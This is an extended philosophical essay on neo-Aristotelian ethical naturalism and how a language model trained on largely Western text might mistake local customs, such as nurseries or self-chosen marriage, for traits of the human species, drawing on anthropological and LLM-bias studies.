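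The Martian has the advantage of having grown up in no human society, so it would find a nursery and a shared sleeping mat equally strange. A language model is also an outsider, but it learns from writers who find one of them ordinary, and it may pick up their expectations along with their information. In the 90-society study, when no society was specified, the models' ratings resembled their own picture of the United States or Australia.

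The word "we" can hide this. If Thompson is right about the concept "human", a Martian who used it would be referring to Martians. A model that writes "we all need other people" has taken the sentence from writers who could know it from within, as the model cannot. Those writers often did not mean the whole species. A columnist in Ohio who complains that we have forgotten how to look after our parents probably does not mean to include the Tsimane.

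Testimony can, to some extent, pass on what people know from within. When someone complains of a headache, her friend learns that she has one, though not in the way she knows it herself. This hardly matters for pain and hunger, because people in every society have them. For more specific claims, the listener relies on the speaker to have separated what she knows as a human being from what she knows as a member of her society. Most speakers have not tried to do this, so what they pass on is at least partly their own society's version of human life.

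Some speakers are better placed than others to make comparisons. A woman who raised one child in X and another in Z can report which of her certainties she still held after the move. Her account does not prove anything about the species, but she can compare the two places from experience. Someone who has always lived in X cannot, and a Martian could compare them only from outside.

### The practically wise person

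Perhaps the knowledge comes from being a good person instead of from simple reflection, as Lott argues in *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* (2012). Critics had objected that it was naive to think justice is natural to human beings. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, for example, cited research suggesting that people value high rank too much for any kind of justice. Lott replies that knowledge of goodness in human action does not come from the natural sciences.

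Moosavi sets out the reasoning in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*. What is good in a creature depends on how its kind characteristically lives, and humans live by practical reason, meaning they act on what they take to be good reasons. Understanding how humans live well therefore requires understanding which reasons are good, and empirical science cannot settle that. Practically wise people have this understanding because acquiring virtue has made them properly sensitive to what matters. Lott compares it to a craftsperson's know-how.

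If Lott is right, an AI should pay more attention to the judgments of wise people than to what people say on average. But it has to find the wise people first. The written record contains many descriptions of them, but for most of history those descriptions came from the few who could write, who may have admired people like themselves. If recognising practical wisdom takes practical wisdom, a reader who starts without any has no obvious way to tell who is wise.

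The comparison with a craft is helpful here, partly because it fails where results are hard to judge. European carpenters push a saw and Japanese carpenters pull it. An apprentice who had read only European manuals might think that pulling was a mistake, but could find out otherwise by looking at a Japanese carpenter's joints, since even a poor carpenter can see whether a joint holds. Some results of a way of life are just as easy to judge. Nobody needs much wisdom to see that something has gone wrong when many children die. But it takes practical wisdom to judge whether it is a success or a failure when a grown son moves a thousand miles from his parents for a better job, so that judgment can't serve as an independent test of whether someone has practical wisdom.

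Lott could say that a wise person would not condemn the families in Z without asking their reasons. That is surely true, since being sensitive to what matters includes being sensitive to other people's circumstances. But then the wise person needs to hear from the families in Z, so fieldwork is necessary after all. Groll and Lott make their remark about fieldwork when discussing bobcats, but it seems to apply at least as much to human beings, who live in so many ways.

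Moosavi instead objects that Lott answers a question about knowledge when the critics were asking about nature. The norms of practical reason are no more obviously part of the natural world than moral norms are, so if a natural history depends on them, we need some further reason to call it natural. This also matters for an AI that learns from text. If a writer has to decide which reasons are good before describing how humans live, the description already includes that evaluation. A reader could mistake one society's standards for plain facts about the species, and would have no separate step at which to question them.

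### Do beliefs that fit together support one another?

Thompson and John Hacker-Wright, another of Foot's defenders, hold that she never meant to justify her picture of a sound human being and that she relies on moral norms which have no further ground. In *Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form*, Jordan (2016) regards this lack of grounding as a weakness, and thinks naturalists should explain how people could be justified in trusting their norms. He draws his explanation from coherentists, who hold that no belief has to serve as the foundation for the others and that people are justified in holding beliefs that support and explain one another, like the answers in a crossword.

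Checking for coherence suits a natural history, whose entries are supposed to form a connected system, and it can sometimes correct a society from within. American abolitionists could quote the Declaration of Independence's statement that all men are created equal against slaveholders who revered the document. They did not need evidence from abroad to show that something was wrong, because the slaveholders' own beliefs conflicted.

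The nursery is a harder case. Suppose people in X believe that babies should learn to settle by themselves, that couples need privacy and that a decent house has several bedrooms, while people in Z believe that a baby left alone is neglected, that mothers should feed through the night and that families belong together. A separate room for the baby fits the beliefs in X, and sleeping next to the baby fits those in Z. Coherence alone does not favour either set, and someone who has only the beliefs of X will not find a conflict among them that prompts them to question where the baby should sleep.

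Conflicts appear once the beliefs of both societies are in the same system. Someone who tries to reconcile them may find a more general entry that fits both, for example that adults sleep where they can hear the baby cry. Jordan's approach could therefore work well for a naturalist with evidence from many societies, but with evidence from only one, it mostly makes people more confident in what they already believed.

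Agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree reached their views separately. Suppose a person endorses a claim about human life with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the claim is true. Starting from even odds, ten independent endorsements raise them to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten people took the claim from the same upbringing, and would always have agreed with one another whether or not it was true, their endorsements count as one and the odds are only 2 to 1. People in a real society are somewhere in between, because they argue with one another and lead different lives. A hundred thousand parenting blogs from X are better evidence than one, but far less than a hundred thousand times better.

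The same caution applies when an AI checks an entry against its other beliefs, or when a developer asks several models and they agree. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text. All four models in the 90-society study understated how much norms differ between societies, so their agreement would have misled anyone who took it as confirmation.

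## Telling a local custom from a trait of the species

An AI could have good, independent accounts of daily life from hundreds of societies and still not know which practices are traits of the species and which are local customs. People commonly use four tests to tell them apart. All are reasonable, but each gives the wrong answer in some clear cases.

### Four tests and where they fail

The most obvious test of whether something is a trait of the species is whether it is found everywhere, but this test can be wrong in both directions. Tooth decay is found everywhere, yet it isn't part of human nature. A healthy thyroid is, but before iodised salt, goitres were so common in some Alpine valleys that a traveller could have thought healthy thyroids were particular to people in the lowlands.

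Foot instead asked whether something has a function in the life of the species. This test excludes tooth decay but admits many customs. Driving on the left, for example, prevents head-on collisions in Britain. *Getting On in a Varied World* (Andreou, 2006) raises a more disturbing case. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that mothers in some conditions have neglected or killed babies of one sex because babies of the other sex would leave them more descendants. If Hrdy is right, a test based on survival and reproduction would count this practice as a sound human trait. Foot could reply that she never reduced human good to survival and reproduction. That excludes infanticide, but anyone applying the test must then already know what human good is.

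Whether something develops without special teaching is also a poor test of whether it is natural to the species. A child in Lisbon learns Portuguese without lessons, though most humans never speak it. Lion cubs, in one of Foot's examples, need their mother to teach them to hunt. The test is least suitable for morality. Thompson holds that a parent who teaches a daughter, by example and precept, to take justice seriously is giving her what humans need to grasp practical truth. Callicles, a character in Plato, thought that this kind of upbringing puts people in mental shackles. Both sides accept that some upbringings deform people but disagree about which. Thompson's account does not supply a better test, because it leaves unresolved how anyone learns a truth about the species from the practices of one place.

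The last test is whether every human life needs the thing to go well. Plenty of people live well without having children or making music, yet both belong in any full account of how humans live. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, argues that many kinds of life are good and that they share the flourishing of our natural capacities. If so, very few specific activities are necessary for all of them. People also tend to imagine human life as life in their own surroundings. Someone who has only lived in a modern city could easily think nobody can live well without money.

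A practice that passes all four tests is a better candidate for a species trait than one that passes only one, since the tests fail in different cases. But people usually apply all four assuming there is only one way to be a sound human being.

### Catkins and twigs

Foot inferred from the human need for justice that injustice is a defect. This follows only if a species has a single sound type, and Andreou argues that this assumption is unsafe. As a counterexample, Andreou invents a flying insect called the bleeker. Cues in a bleeker's early surroundings determine whether it becomes near-seeing or far-seeing, and each kind of sight suits the conditions in which the insect will live. Neither kind is defective, and the species would do worse if it had only one.

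Some geometrid moths are a real example. They hatch two broods of caterpillars a year. The spring brood feeds on catkins, the oak's drooping flowers, and grows knobbly and wrinkled like them. By summer the catkins have gone, so the second brood eats leaves and grows to look like a twig. Both disguises fool predators. Experiments found that a caterpillar's diet in its first three days determines which form it takes.

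Andreou then imagines a two-legged species in which early cues make some individuals just and others unjust, each in a way that suits their circumstances, and asks how Foot knows that humans are different. An individual might also switch between just and unjust behavior. A mother bird that bravely drives a predator from the nest may do nothing while an older chick kills the youngest, and in many species this leaves her with more surviving young than if she tried to raise them all.

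The argument shows that Foot needs a further premise, but it gives much less support to Andreou's stronger view that, for humans, a mixture of moral and immoral behaviour is probably sound. The evidence that people switch easily includes a 1972 experiment in which 87.5% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, against 4% of those who hadn't. Two attempts to repeat it in the 1970s failed. Even if people do switch easily, it doesn't follow that switching is good for them. Biologists could change the caterpillars' diet and see how each disguise helped the caterpillar, but nobody has done anything comparable for injustice.

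### Entries with conditions

The caterpillars still have a natural history, but the description of their appearance has to be conditional. A caterpillar looks like a catkin if it has fed on catkins, and like a twig if it has fed on leaves. This is otherwise an ordinary natural-historical judgment, and it still sets a standard, since a caterpillar that fed on leaves but looked like a catkin would be defective. The corresponding form for people is "humans do A in conditions C and B in conditions D".

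Suppose one theory says that these caterpillars always look like twigs, and another says that they do so only after eating leaves. A naturalist who visits the oaks only in July can't tell which is right, because both theories predict twig-like caterpillars then. Each July sighting is equally probable under either theory, so even a million of them would leave the odds between the theories unchanged. A few healthy caterpillars in April would settle the matter, though a naturalist who already trusted the first theory might dismiss any that didn't look like twigs as diseased.

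Relying on text makes it harder to tell a local custom from a trait of the species, because people seldom mention conditions that never vary where they live. A father in Ohio who writes about putting the baby to bed doesn't add that the house is heated. Much of the text a language model is trained on comes from people with heating, police and wages, and what it learns about sleep, revenge or generosity could depend on any of these. Adding accounts from elsewhere can show that a behavior varies, but not immediately why, since societies without central heating often differ from Ohio in many other ways.

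The conditional form is also easy to misuse. "Humans speak Portuguese in Portugal" fits it, but the condition is just the name of a place. A baby who moves from Lisbon to Chennai will grow up speaking Tamil, so the proper entry is that humans speak the language they grow up hearing. It therefore helps to check whether people change when their conditions do. Migration provides some evidence, although migrants take many of their customs with them.

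A second kind of abuse is more serious. Some economists have argued that slavery tends to arise where land is plentiful and labour is scarce. Even if they are right, keeping slaves is not sound human conduct in those conditions, because the slaves are human beings too and the practice ruins their lives. Adding a condition can stop a naturalist from mistaking one healthy variant for the only one, but the naturalist still has to judge which variants are healthy.

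### Does it matter whether they meant it?

Psychologists had good reason to believe that people everywhere condemn deliberate harm more than accidental harm. Experiments, brain scans, studies of babies and surveys of legal systems all supported the idea, but almost all the evidence came from large industrial societies. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the Tsimane. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a Ukrainian village.

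Each participant heard four short stories about hitting a person, stealing a bag, poisoning a village well or eating a forbidden food. In one, the character acted on purpose, and in another, by accident. The other two left out the intention and gave the character a motive for or against the act. The researchers varied which offence went with which version. Participants rated how bad the act was, how far the character deserved punishment and what other people would think of the character, each on a five-point scale. Motives affected the ratings about as much as stated intentions did, so the researchers combined them into high and low intent.

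Across all the societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a more severe rating by about 5. If half of the participants would rate a low-intent act above a given level of severity, about 83% would rate the same act above that level when intent was high, because the odds would rise from 1 to 1 to 5 to 1. The table shows the same calculation for three of the offences.

| Offence | High intent multiplies the odds by | 50% would become |
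|---|---|---|
| Theft | 20 | 95% |
| Poisoning a well | 7 | 88% |
| Eating a forbidden food | 1.5 | 60% |

These averages hide large differences between societies. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It made no significant overall difference among the Himba or on Yasawa, a Fijian island where, according to *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, people live in clans and rely on fishing and gardening. Even for theft and poisoning, which participants considered the most harmful acts, intent mattered little or not at all to the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans.

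In another set of stories, one man hit another for various reasons. Virtually every society, including Yasawa, largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to reach a bucket to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles were much more lenient if he was insane or wrongly thought he was breaking up a fight, but Yasawans made no allowance for either. No society was more lenient because he sincerely believed that hitting weak people toughens them up. Barrett and colleagues concluded that a person's reasons affect moral judgment everywhere, but that how much they matter varies a good deal. They suggest that the strong Western emphasis on intentions may come from norms that developed within the last few thousand years.

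In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, written for Cognition and Culture, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the ratings are comparable. Words for "bad" or "punish" may not match across the languages. The theft takes place among strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another. Yasawans also gave almost the same mild rating to every offence in the first set, and may have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. Barrett replied that differences in how people understood the stories could explain some, much or even all of the variation. But the Yasawans did rate self-defence and necessity more leniently, so they were not giving the same answer to everything.

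Barrett later reinterpreted the results with Saxe, arguing in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) that people in every society consider intentions in some situations and disregard them in others. In the statistical model of the 2016 data, the effect of intent varied about as much between offences as between societies (variances of 0.25 and 0.26).

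Astuti and Bloch (2015), for example, found in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe on the community whether or not the couple knew they were related. But if someone kills a neighbour's chicken, the same people distinguish between an accident, which calls for an apology and a replacement, and a deliberate act, which goes before the village assembly.

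Americans do something similar. Under U.S. law, the owner of a wild animal must pay for the damage it does, however careful the owner was. Companies can be liable for injuries that nobody in them intended or could have foreseen, much as families in many societies owe compensation when one of their members kills someone. American students assign more liability to a truck driver for hitting a cyclist when the driver is on a business trip.

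These cases suggest that humans give intentions more weight when deciding whom to blame, and less when deciding who must repair the damage or when a whole group is responsible. An entry with these conditions would cover both a court in Los Angeles and a village in Madagascar without naming either. A reader with only American text could find both halves of the entry, but would have to connect company liability law with what people say about blame.

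Other conditions may help explain the remaining differences between societies. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a well, so that an accident is hardly an excuse. They also cite a re-analysis in which societies with closer kinship ties excused mistakes less. Ten societies are far too few to separate the effects of water and kinship from everything else that varies among them.

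### How general should an entry be?

Another way to repair a false entry is to make it more general, as when "the jellyfish feeds at dusk" became "the jellyfish feeds when its prey is nearby." "Humans marry one partner of their choice" is a poor entry, because most of the societies that anthropologists have described allowed a man more than one wife, and in many of them families arranged the match. "Humans regulate marriage" is much better. Even that may be too specific, since among the Mosuo of south-western China many couples traditionally didn't marry or live together. The man visited at night and returned to his mother's house in the morning. The Mosuo do have rules about who may visit whom, so "humans regulate who may have children with whom" would include them.

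Each of these steps makes the entry more likely to be true but less useful. Someone who accepts that humans marry a partner of their choice can immediately object to a forced marriage, but someone who accepts only that humans regulate marriage cannot, because forcing a couple to marry is one way of regulating it. The best entry is presumably the most specific one that holds everywhere, with any known conditions added. A naturalist who has read about only a few societies will tend to stop at an entry that is too specific, because nothing they have read contradicts it.

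Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, takes from Aristotle a way to find the right level. It starts with spheres of life in which practically every human being has to make choices, such as facing death, managing bodily appetites and sharing scarce resources. A "thin" account defines a virtue as whatever disposes a person to choose well in one of these spheres. Courage, for example, is whatever it takes to respond well to the fear of death. A "thick" account describes what choosing well consists of, and this differs between societies. Nussbaum compares this to the word "thunder". People first used it for the noise in the clouds, whatever that was, so those who attributed the noise to Zeus and those who later explained it by physics were disagreeing about the same thing. Similarly, Christian humility and the Greek ideal of a great soul are competing answers to the question of how people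 should regard their own worth.

One objection is that the spheres themselves differ between cultures. The fear of death depends on what people think death is, and sexual desire depends partly on what a society teaches about it. Nussbaum accepts that no human experience is free of culture, but thinks the overlap is large enough for a common discussion, because everyone has a body, starts life as a hungry baby and will die. This seems right about hunger and infancy but less convincing about property. Aristotle complained that abolishing private property would remove the opportunity for generosity, but one can imagine human lives without private property, and Nussbaum leaves open whether the virtues of managing it belong on the list.

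By itself, the thin version hardly guides anyone's actions, since telling a frightened soldier to respond well to danger is no help. It becomes more useful when people compare answers. Aristotle mentions a law in the city of Cyme that made a man accused of murder automatically guilty if the accuser could produce enough of his own relatives as witnesses. Anyone who agrees that a trial should establish who did the killing can see that this is a bad way to hold one. Nussbaum expects such comparisons to eliminate many answers and leave perhaps a few, or else one general answer with local versions. For example, friends in England and in ancient Athens can be equally good friends while having different customs about visiting.

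So the thin version can guide people by ruling out answers, but only answers they have heard of. They also need a neutral name for the sphere. Nussbaum points out that Aristotle's name for the virtue concerning anger, "mildness of temper", already favours one answer. An AI that called a sphere "romantic relationships" would likewise bias the question against families who arrange marriages.

### Where babies sleep

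Real societies, like the invented ones, differ in whether parents put babies in a separate room or sleep beside them. Richardson reports in *Exploring Mother-Infant Bedsharing Through a Cross-Cultural Lens* that almost 60% of infants in five English-speaking countries fall asleep on their own, compared with 4% in a group of mostly Asian countries. Researchers have described bedsharing as nearly universal outside the West.

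But practices may differ less than attitudes do. McKenna, in *Cosleeping Around The World*, notes that 60% of Japanese parents said in 1998 that they shared a bed with their baby, only about 16% more than American parents. This is compatible with Richardson's figures, since a baby who falls asleep alone may well be in its parents' bed later in the night. McKenna suggests that the greater difference is that Japanese parents regard bed-sharing as normal. American parents who share a bed with their baby but think it is wrong may not write about it. If so, a corpus would represent the American ideal better than what American parents actually do.

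Climate may also affect sleeping arrangements. Fatherly's *Nighty Night*, an article for parents, summarises the anthropologist John Whiting's surveys of non-industrial societies. In half of 136 societies, the mother and child slept in one bed and the father in another. People slept separately more often in warm places, and in parts of the Amazon even spouses sleep in separate hammocks. A popular article is not strong evidence, but writers in heated houses would not think to mention a condition like warmth.

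Someone who has just learned how unusual the Western nursery is might overcorrect and write that human babies sleep in their mothers' beds, which would make parents in Ohio who use a cot seem defective. *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome in Cross-Cultural Perspective* argues that sleeping close to a parent is biologically, psychologically and socially the most appropriate arrangement for an infant, but a baby can do that in a cot next to its parents' bed. The *International Child Care Practices Study*, which surveyed parents at 21 centres in 17 countries, listed sharing a bed as a risk factor for sudden infant death and sharing a room with an adult as protective. McKenna thinks the danger depends on how people share the bed. Soft bedding, and parents who smoke or have been drinking, make it much more dangerous, so an entry on infant sleep that omitted these conditions could lead to a baby's death.

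Even the reasons parents give for an arrangement may hold only in some places. *Parental behaviors and sleep outcomes in infants and toddlers* found that what parents do at bedtime and during the night predicts young children's sleep better in predominantly white regions. Western books that advise parents to let a baby settle by itself could be right about the families their authors studied and still give poor advice for Japan.

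A more defensible entry is that human babies sleep where someone can attend to them during the night. A mat, a cot beside the bed and a nursery with a monitor can all fit this description, but a place where nobody will hear the baby does not. The entry gives no reason to prefer the nursery to the mat, although bedding, heat and feeding may give one in a particular home.

### If human nature changes

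Matthew Congdon argues in *Changing Our Nature* that naturalists should not separate traits from customs by looking for what never changes. Philosophers have often assumed that moral standards can be objective only if they rest on something permanent. Kant, for example, held that a moral principle must apply to every rational being at every time. But a neo-Aristotelian bases moral standards on the human life form, and life forms evolve. Foot said that a natural history is true of a species at a given period. Wolves need to hunt together, whatever any wolf would prefer, and this would be true even if their remote ancestors had hunted alone. In the same way, promises matter because people have to rely on one another and cannot control one another's minds.

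Congdon also thinks that humans change their nature partly by finding words for it. Describing a feeling or a relationship can alter it, whereas the word "microbiome" did not alter the gut bacteria that had long helped people to digest food. Two friends who work out what their friendship means to them may both discover something that was already there and change it. They can also get it wrong, for instance by failing to notice that one of them is jealous. On a larger scale, Congdon argues that terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" named real wrongs that people had long suffered, and that the movements that introduced the terms also made new ways of living possible.

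If this is right, a trait of the species can be recent, and its absence from old records does not show that it is only a local custom. But Congdon doesn't say clearly when a change in one society's way of life becomes a change in the human life form. Congdon thinks this may happen when mass movements change how people understand human goods on a large scale. Some large movements reach only a few countries, and those countries may be the ones that produce the most text. If words help shape what they describe, these countries could influence what human nature becomes as well as how an AI describes it.

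Congdon sees a related difficulty with societies that exist at the same time. If each puts human needs into words differently, and the words affect the needs, it is not obvious that the societies still share one life form. Congdon answers that people from different societies can recognise needs they have in common, and that they partly create their common humanity by talking about it. That conversation needs people from both societies, but the Tsimane, whom most readers know only through visitors' reports, have had little chance to disagree with what others write about human beings.

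## From a supposed human trait to a moral verdict

A zoologist who wrongly writes that umbrella jellies feed at dusk does the jellies no harm. A false description of human beings can do more harm, because neo-Aristotelian naturalists judge people by such descriptions.

### The inference, premise by premise

Suppose that Kavitha, a 29-year-old accountant in Chennai, asks her parents to find her a husband. They suggest several men. She meets three of them, turns down two and marries the third. A reader who has learned about human life mainly from American text might reason like this:

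1. Human beings choose their own spouses.
2. So a human being who does not choose her own spouse is defective in that respect.
3. Kavitha is a human being.
4. Kavitha let her parents choose her husband.
5. So Kavitha is defective in that respect.
6. Marrying is something people do on purpose, so the defect must be in her will, or in the upbringing that formed it.

The first five steps contain one judgment of each of Thompson's five types. Together they have the same form as a dentist's finding that a patient's bite is defective because a molar is missing. The last step turns their conclusion into a moral judgment.

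The local custom enters most obviously in the first premise, which Foot would not have accepted without more evidence. Her case for justice was that human beings cannot get on without it. A similar defense of the premise about spouses would have to show that people cannot get on without choosing their own, but many societies have got on for centuries with parents choosing. A writer who already believes the premise can still easily think of a purpose that choosing serves, such as making couples more likely to be compatible. That may be a good reason to let people choose, but it does not show that anything is wrong with a woman who would rather have her parents' help.

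Custom can also affect how people describe what Kavitha did. Thompson holds that we need some idea of how a kind of creature lives before we can say what one of them is doing. Kavitha's neighbours might say that she chose her husband with her parents' help, since she turned down two other men. The American reader, who expects people to find their own partners, says that she let her parents choose. The reader then judges her by the same idea of human life that shaped this description, and finds that she falls short, so the description and the standard will seem to confirm each other.

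People who take the last step tend to look for a cause. The jellyfish expert who thought the first specimen was stunted suspected a pollutant. Similarly, a reader who thinks Kavitha has a stunted will is likely to suspect a domineering father.

Thompson accepts that people also judge living things by other standards. A tree can be badly deformed as a Japanese black pine and still win a prize at a bonsai exhibition. The exhibition's standards are fine as long as the judges apply them to bonsai. A parochial judgment applies a standard where it doesn't belong, as a bonsai judge would by marking down the pines in a forest for being tall.

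The verdict on Kavitha is also harsher than it may sound. Andreou points out in *Getting On in a Varied World* that someone whose defective will serves their purposes well could ask why a rational person should want to be rid of it. Foot answers that a rational will just is a naturally sound one. If so, calling Kavitha's will defective implies that she reasons badly, and she could not reply that the arrangement suits her.

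### Two ways to be wrong

An AI can judge a sound practice defective because it is foreign to the culture that dominates its training text, or miss a real defect because it is common in that culture. Kavitha's marriage, as described so far, seems sound, so the American reader has made the first error.

Now suppose that her parents threatened never to speak to her again, and kept her from going to work until she agreed. Her parents are clearly acting unjustly in this version, but the inference still implies that the fault is Kavitha's, though she may be doing the best she can. A reader who condemns both marriages because Kavitha didn't choose is wrong about the first, and is right only by luck that something is wrong with the second.

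A different reader might have learned about marriage mainly from the writing of families like Kavitha's, where parents find spouses for their children. This reader would rightly see nothing odd in the first version. In the second, it might see only that a daughter hesitated and her parents persuaded her. It could take the threats for an ordinary part of settling a match and so miss a real defect.

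American text can hide defects too. Suppose a woman in Ohio marries a man she has known for two months, although her sisters have warned her about his temper. A reader who has learned that people marry for love may find this romantic. If ignoring the people who know you best is imprudent, the reader has overlooked a fault because it is familiar. But in Kavitha's case, today's models seem more likely to make the first error, since the models in Jeripity Venkata's audit gave rather individualist advice when nobody named a country.

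Being more tolerant reduces one error but increases the other. A rule that nothing a whole society does can be a defect would protect Kavitha from the American reader's judgment, but it would also make slavery acceptable wherever it was customary. To avoid both errors, a reader has to know whether Kavitha could have refused, which is the main difference between the two versions of her story and isn't recorded in a count of arranged marriages.

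### Aristotle on women and slaves

Aristotle made both errors in his account of human beings. In *Generation of Animals* he treated the male as the proper human form and the female as a failure to reach it. Andreou calls the resulting view of women as defective men "biologically absurd", and says he arrived at it by neglecting the possibility that a species has more than one sound physical type. In the *Politics* he added that women are able to deliberate but that their deliberation lacks authority. Athenian law did deny women authority, since they could not vote and had a father, husband or other male relative as a guardian, but Aristotle wrote as if the lack of authority were a trait of the women themselves.

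He also argued that some people are slaves by nature and are better off with a master, because they can follow another person's reasoning but cannot direct their own lives by reason. His evidence presumably included slaves who spent their days carrying out orders, but their owners would have punished them for doing anything else.

Aristotle had plenty of evidence against this view. He reported that other thinkers considered slavery a mere convention based on force. He admitted that war sometimes enslaved the wrong people, and that slaves often had the bodies of free men. Pasion, a former slave, had been one of the richest bankers in Athens only a few years before Aristotle arrived there. But anyone who believes in natural slaves can say that Pasion was never one of them. Like other generics, the view allowed any number of exceptions, so Aristotle could accept them and still hold it.

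These entries classed sound people as defective. They also made the power of husbands and masters look like a healthy part of human life, so Aristotle missed an injustice that was all around him. An AI with a much larger library could make the same mistake if most of it was written by people in the masters' position.

### "Normal" is partly an ideal

Aristotle's account mixed what was usual in Athens with what he thought best. People seem to do something similar whenever they call a thing normal. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 online survey workers about 20 everyday quantities, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third guessed the average, another third gave the ideal, and the rest said what a normal amount would be. The researchers picked quantities whose average and ideal they expected to differ.

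Participants put the average for television at four hours a day, but those asked for a normal amount said about three. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount was between the average and the ideal, compared with about a third expected by chance. The average alone explained 93% of the variation in the normal amounts (on a logarithmic scale), and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. The increase was small because most of the variation came from comparing very different things, such as calories with hours. A standard comparison of the two statistical models favoured the one with the ideal by 269 to 1.

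The fitted weights were 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal. Taken at face value, halving people's ideal while the average stayed the same would lower the amount they called normal by about 20% (0.5^0.33 ≈ 0.80). Two societies that watched equal amounts of television but had different ideals could therefore have different ideas of how much was normal.

Bear and Knobe found the same mixture when people judged what counts as a large amount, which examples of a category are most typical, and what is normal for a category they had just learned about. Knobe now argues that ideas of normality also influence which traits people consider innate and which conditions they consider diseases, according to a lecture abstract that Bauer posted in *Talk* (2026). A natural history of human beings needs to get two similar judgments right, about what belongs to the species and what is a defect.

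A neo-Aristotelian might welcome these results, because a natural history isn't supposed to report averages, and a word that combines the usual with the good could be what a naturalist needs. But the word reflects what the speaker thinks is good, which depends on the speaker's upbringing. Suppose that American writers call it normal to leave home at eighteen, partly because they admire independence. A reader takes this as a plain fact about human beings, derives a standard from it, and concludes that a thirty-year-old man who lives with his mother has failed to grow up. Because the writers' ideal was part of a description, the reader judged the man by it without having occasion to ask whether it was right.

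### A similar pull in language models

In *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues looked for this mixture in language models. They told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called glubbing and listed the hours that a hundred people spent on it, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number came with a grade from A+ to D−. They then asked the model either to state the average or to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours", and repeated this a hundred times for each way of grading.

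| Hours with the best grades | Average the model stated | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Low | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Close to 45 | 45.01 | 44.95 |

The model got the average right every time, but its picks moved toward the better grades. The downward shift was more than half a standard deviation, and the upward shift was much smaller but still statistically significant. With random grades or none, the picks did not shift significantly. Telling the model to avoid the bias did not remove the effect, which counts against the objection that a model shown a list of grades might reasonably take "pick a sample number" to mean a good number.

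The researchers then asked 15 models about 500 real concepts, and again the samples fell on the ideal side of the average more often than chance would predict. Some of the evidence about real concepts is shaky. In an early version of the paper, a model with its randomness turned off gave 3 as its sample for nearly every question, and 4 as the number of calories a person consumes in a day. Many of its ideals were zero, such as for lies told in a week, so a model that answered 3 to everything would have seemed to lean toward the ideal. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem because the samples stayed at the average when the grades favoured the average.

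The models' ideals differed from those of ordinary people. In an earlier study, people's average ideal number of romantic partners in a lifetime was 5.8, while the model's was 1. People's ideal percentage of high-school students who drink under age was about 14%, while the model's was zero. In their 2025 summary of *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, the researchers report that the pull toward the ideal was stronger in larger models and in those with more post-training. The models are now several generations old, and the experiments concerned quantities, so the results don't show how a current model would judge a person.

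If newer models have the same habit, skewed text could mislead them twice. Suppose that 40% of the world's couples chose each other without their families' help, that the corpus makes this look like 70%, and that most of its writers think everyone should marry that way. A model that moved 30% of the way from the apparent average to the ideal of 100% would put the figure at 79%. Correcting the average to 40% would lower the estimate only to 58%, because the model would still move toward the writers' ideal. This invented example shows why accurate statistics about marriage might not be enough.

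### A judgment can be local and true

The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Germ theory came largely from a few laboratories in France and Germany, but it is true everywhere. This matters especially for moral beliefs, because on Thompson's account everyone's basic practical judgments come from upbringing and reflection. If that origin were enough to discredit a judgment, it would discredit all of them, including the judgment that it is wrong to be parochial.

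But the origin of a belief can show that it is weaker evidence than it seemed. If people in Ohio would have grown up believing that couples should find each other whether or not this was true, their belief is almost no evidence that it is. We then have to see what else supports it.

Two beliefs about marriage illustrate the difference. The first is that nobody should have to marry without consenting. In the West this belief has a fairly local history, since church lawyers in medieval Europe made the couple's consent the test of a valid marriage. But it also has support from elsewhere. Women in many societies have run away from forced marriages, and in the 1940s the Pakistani delegate Shaista Ikramullah championed the article on marriage in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, partly to combat child and forced marriage. The second belief, that couples should find each other without their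 parents' help, has much less support of this kind, because many people whose parents introduced them are content. Someone in Ohio may have learned both beliefs from the same parents and hold them equally firmly, but only the first is a good basis for judging Kavitha's family.

### When less Western answers are worse

Making an AI less Western could also make its moral judgments worse. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had five models answer questions from the World Values Survey and measured how closely each model's answers resembled those of people in WEIRD countries. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional human rights documents.

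The Western score in the table is a rank correlation, so a higher number means the model's answers fitted Western countries better than others. The other columns give the percentage of answers the judges counted as violations.

| Model | Western score | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
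| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

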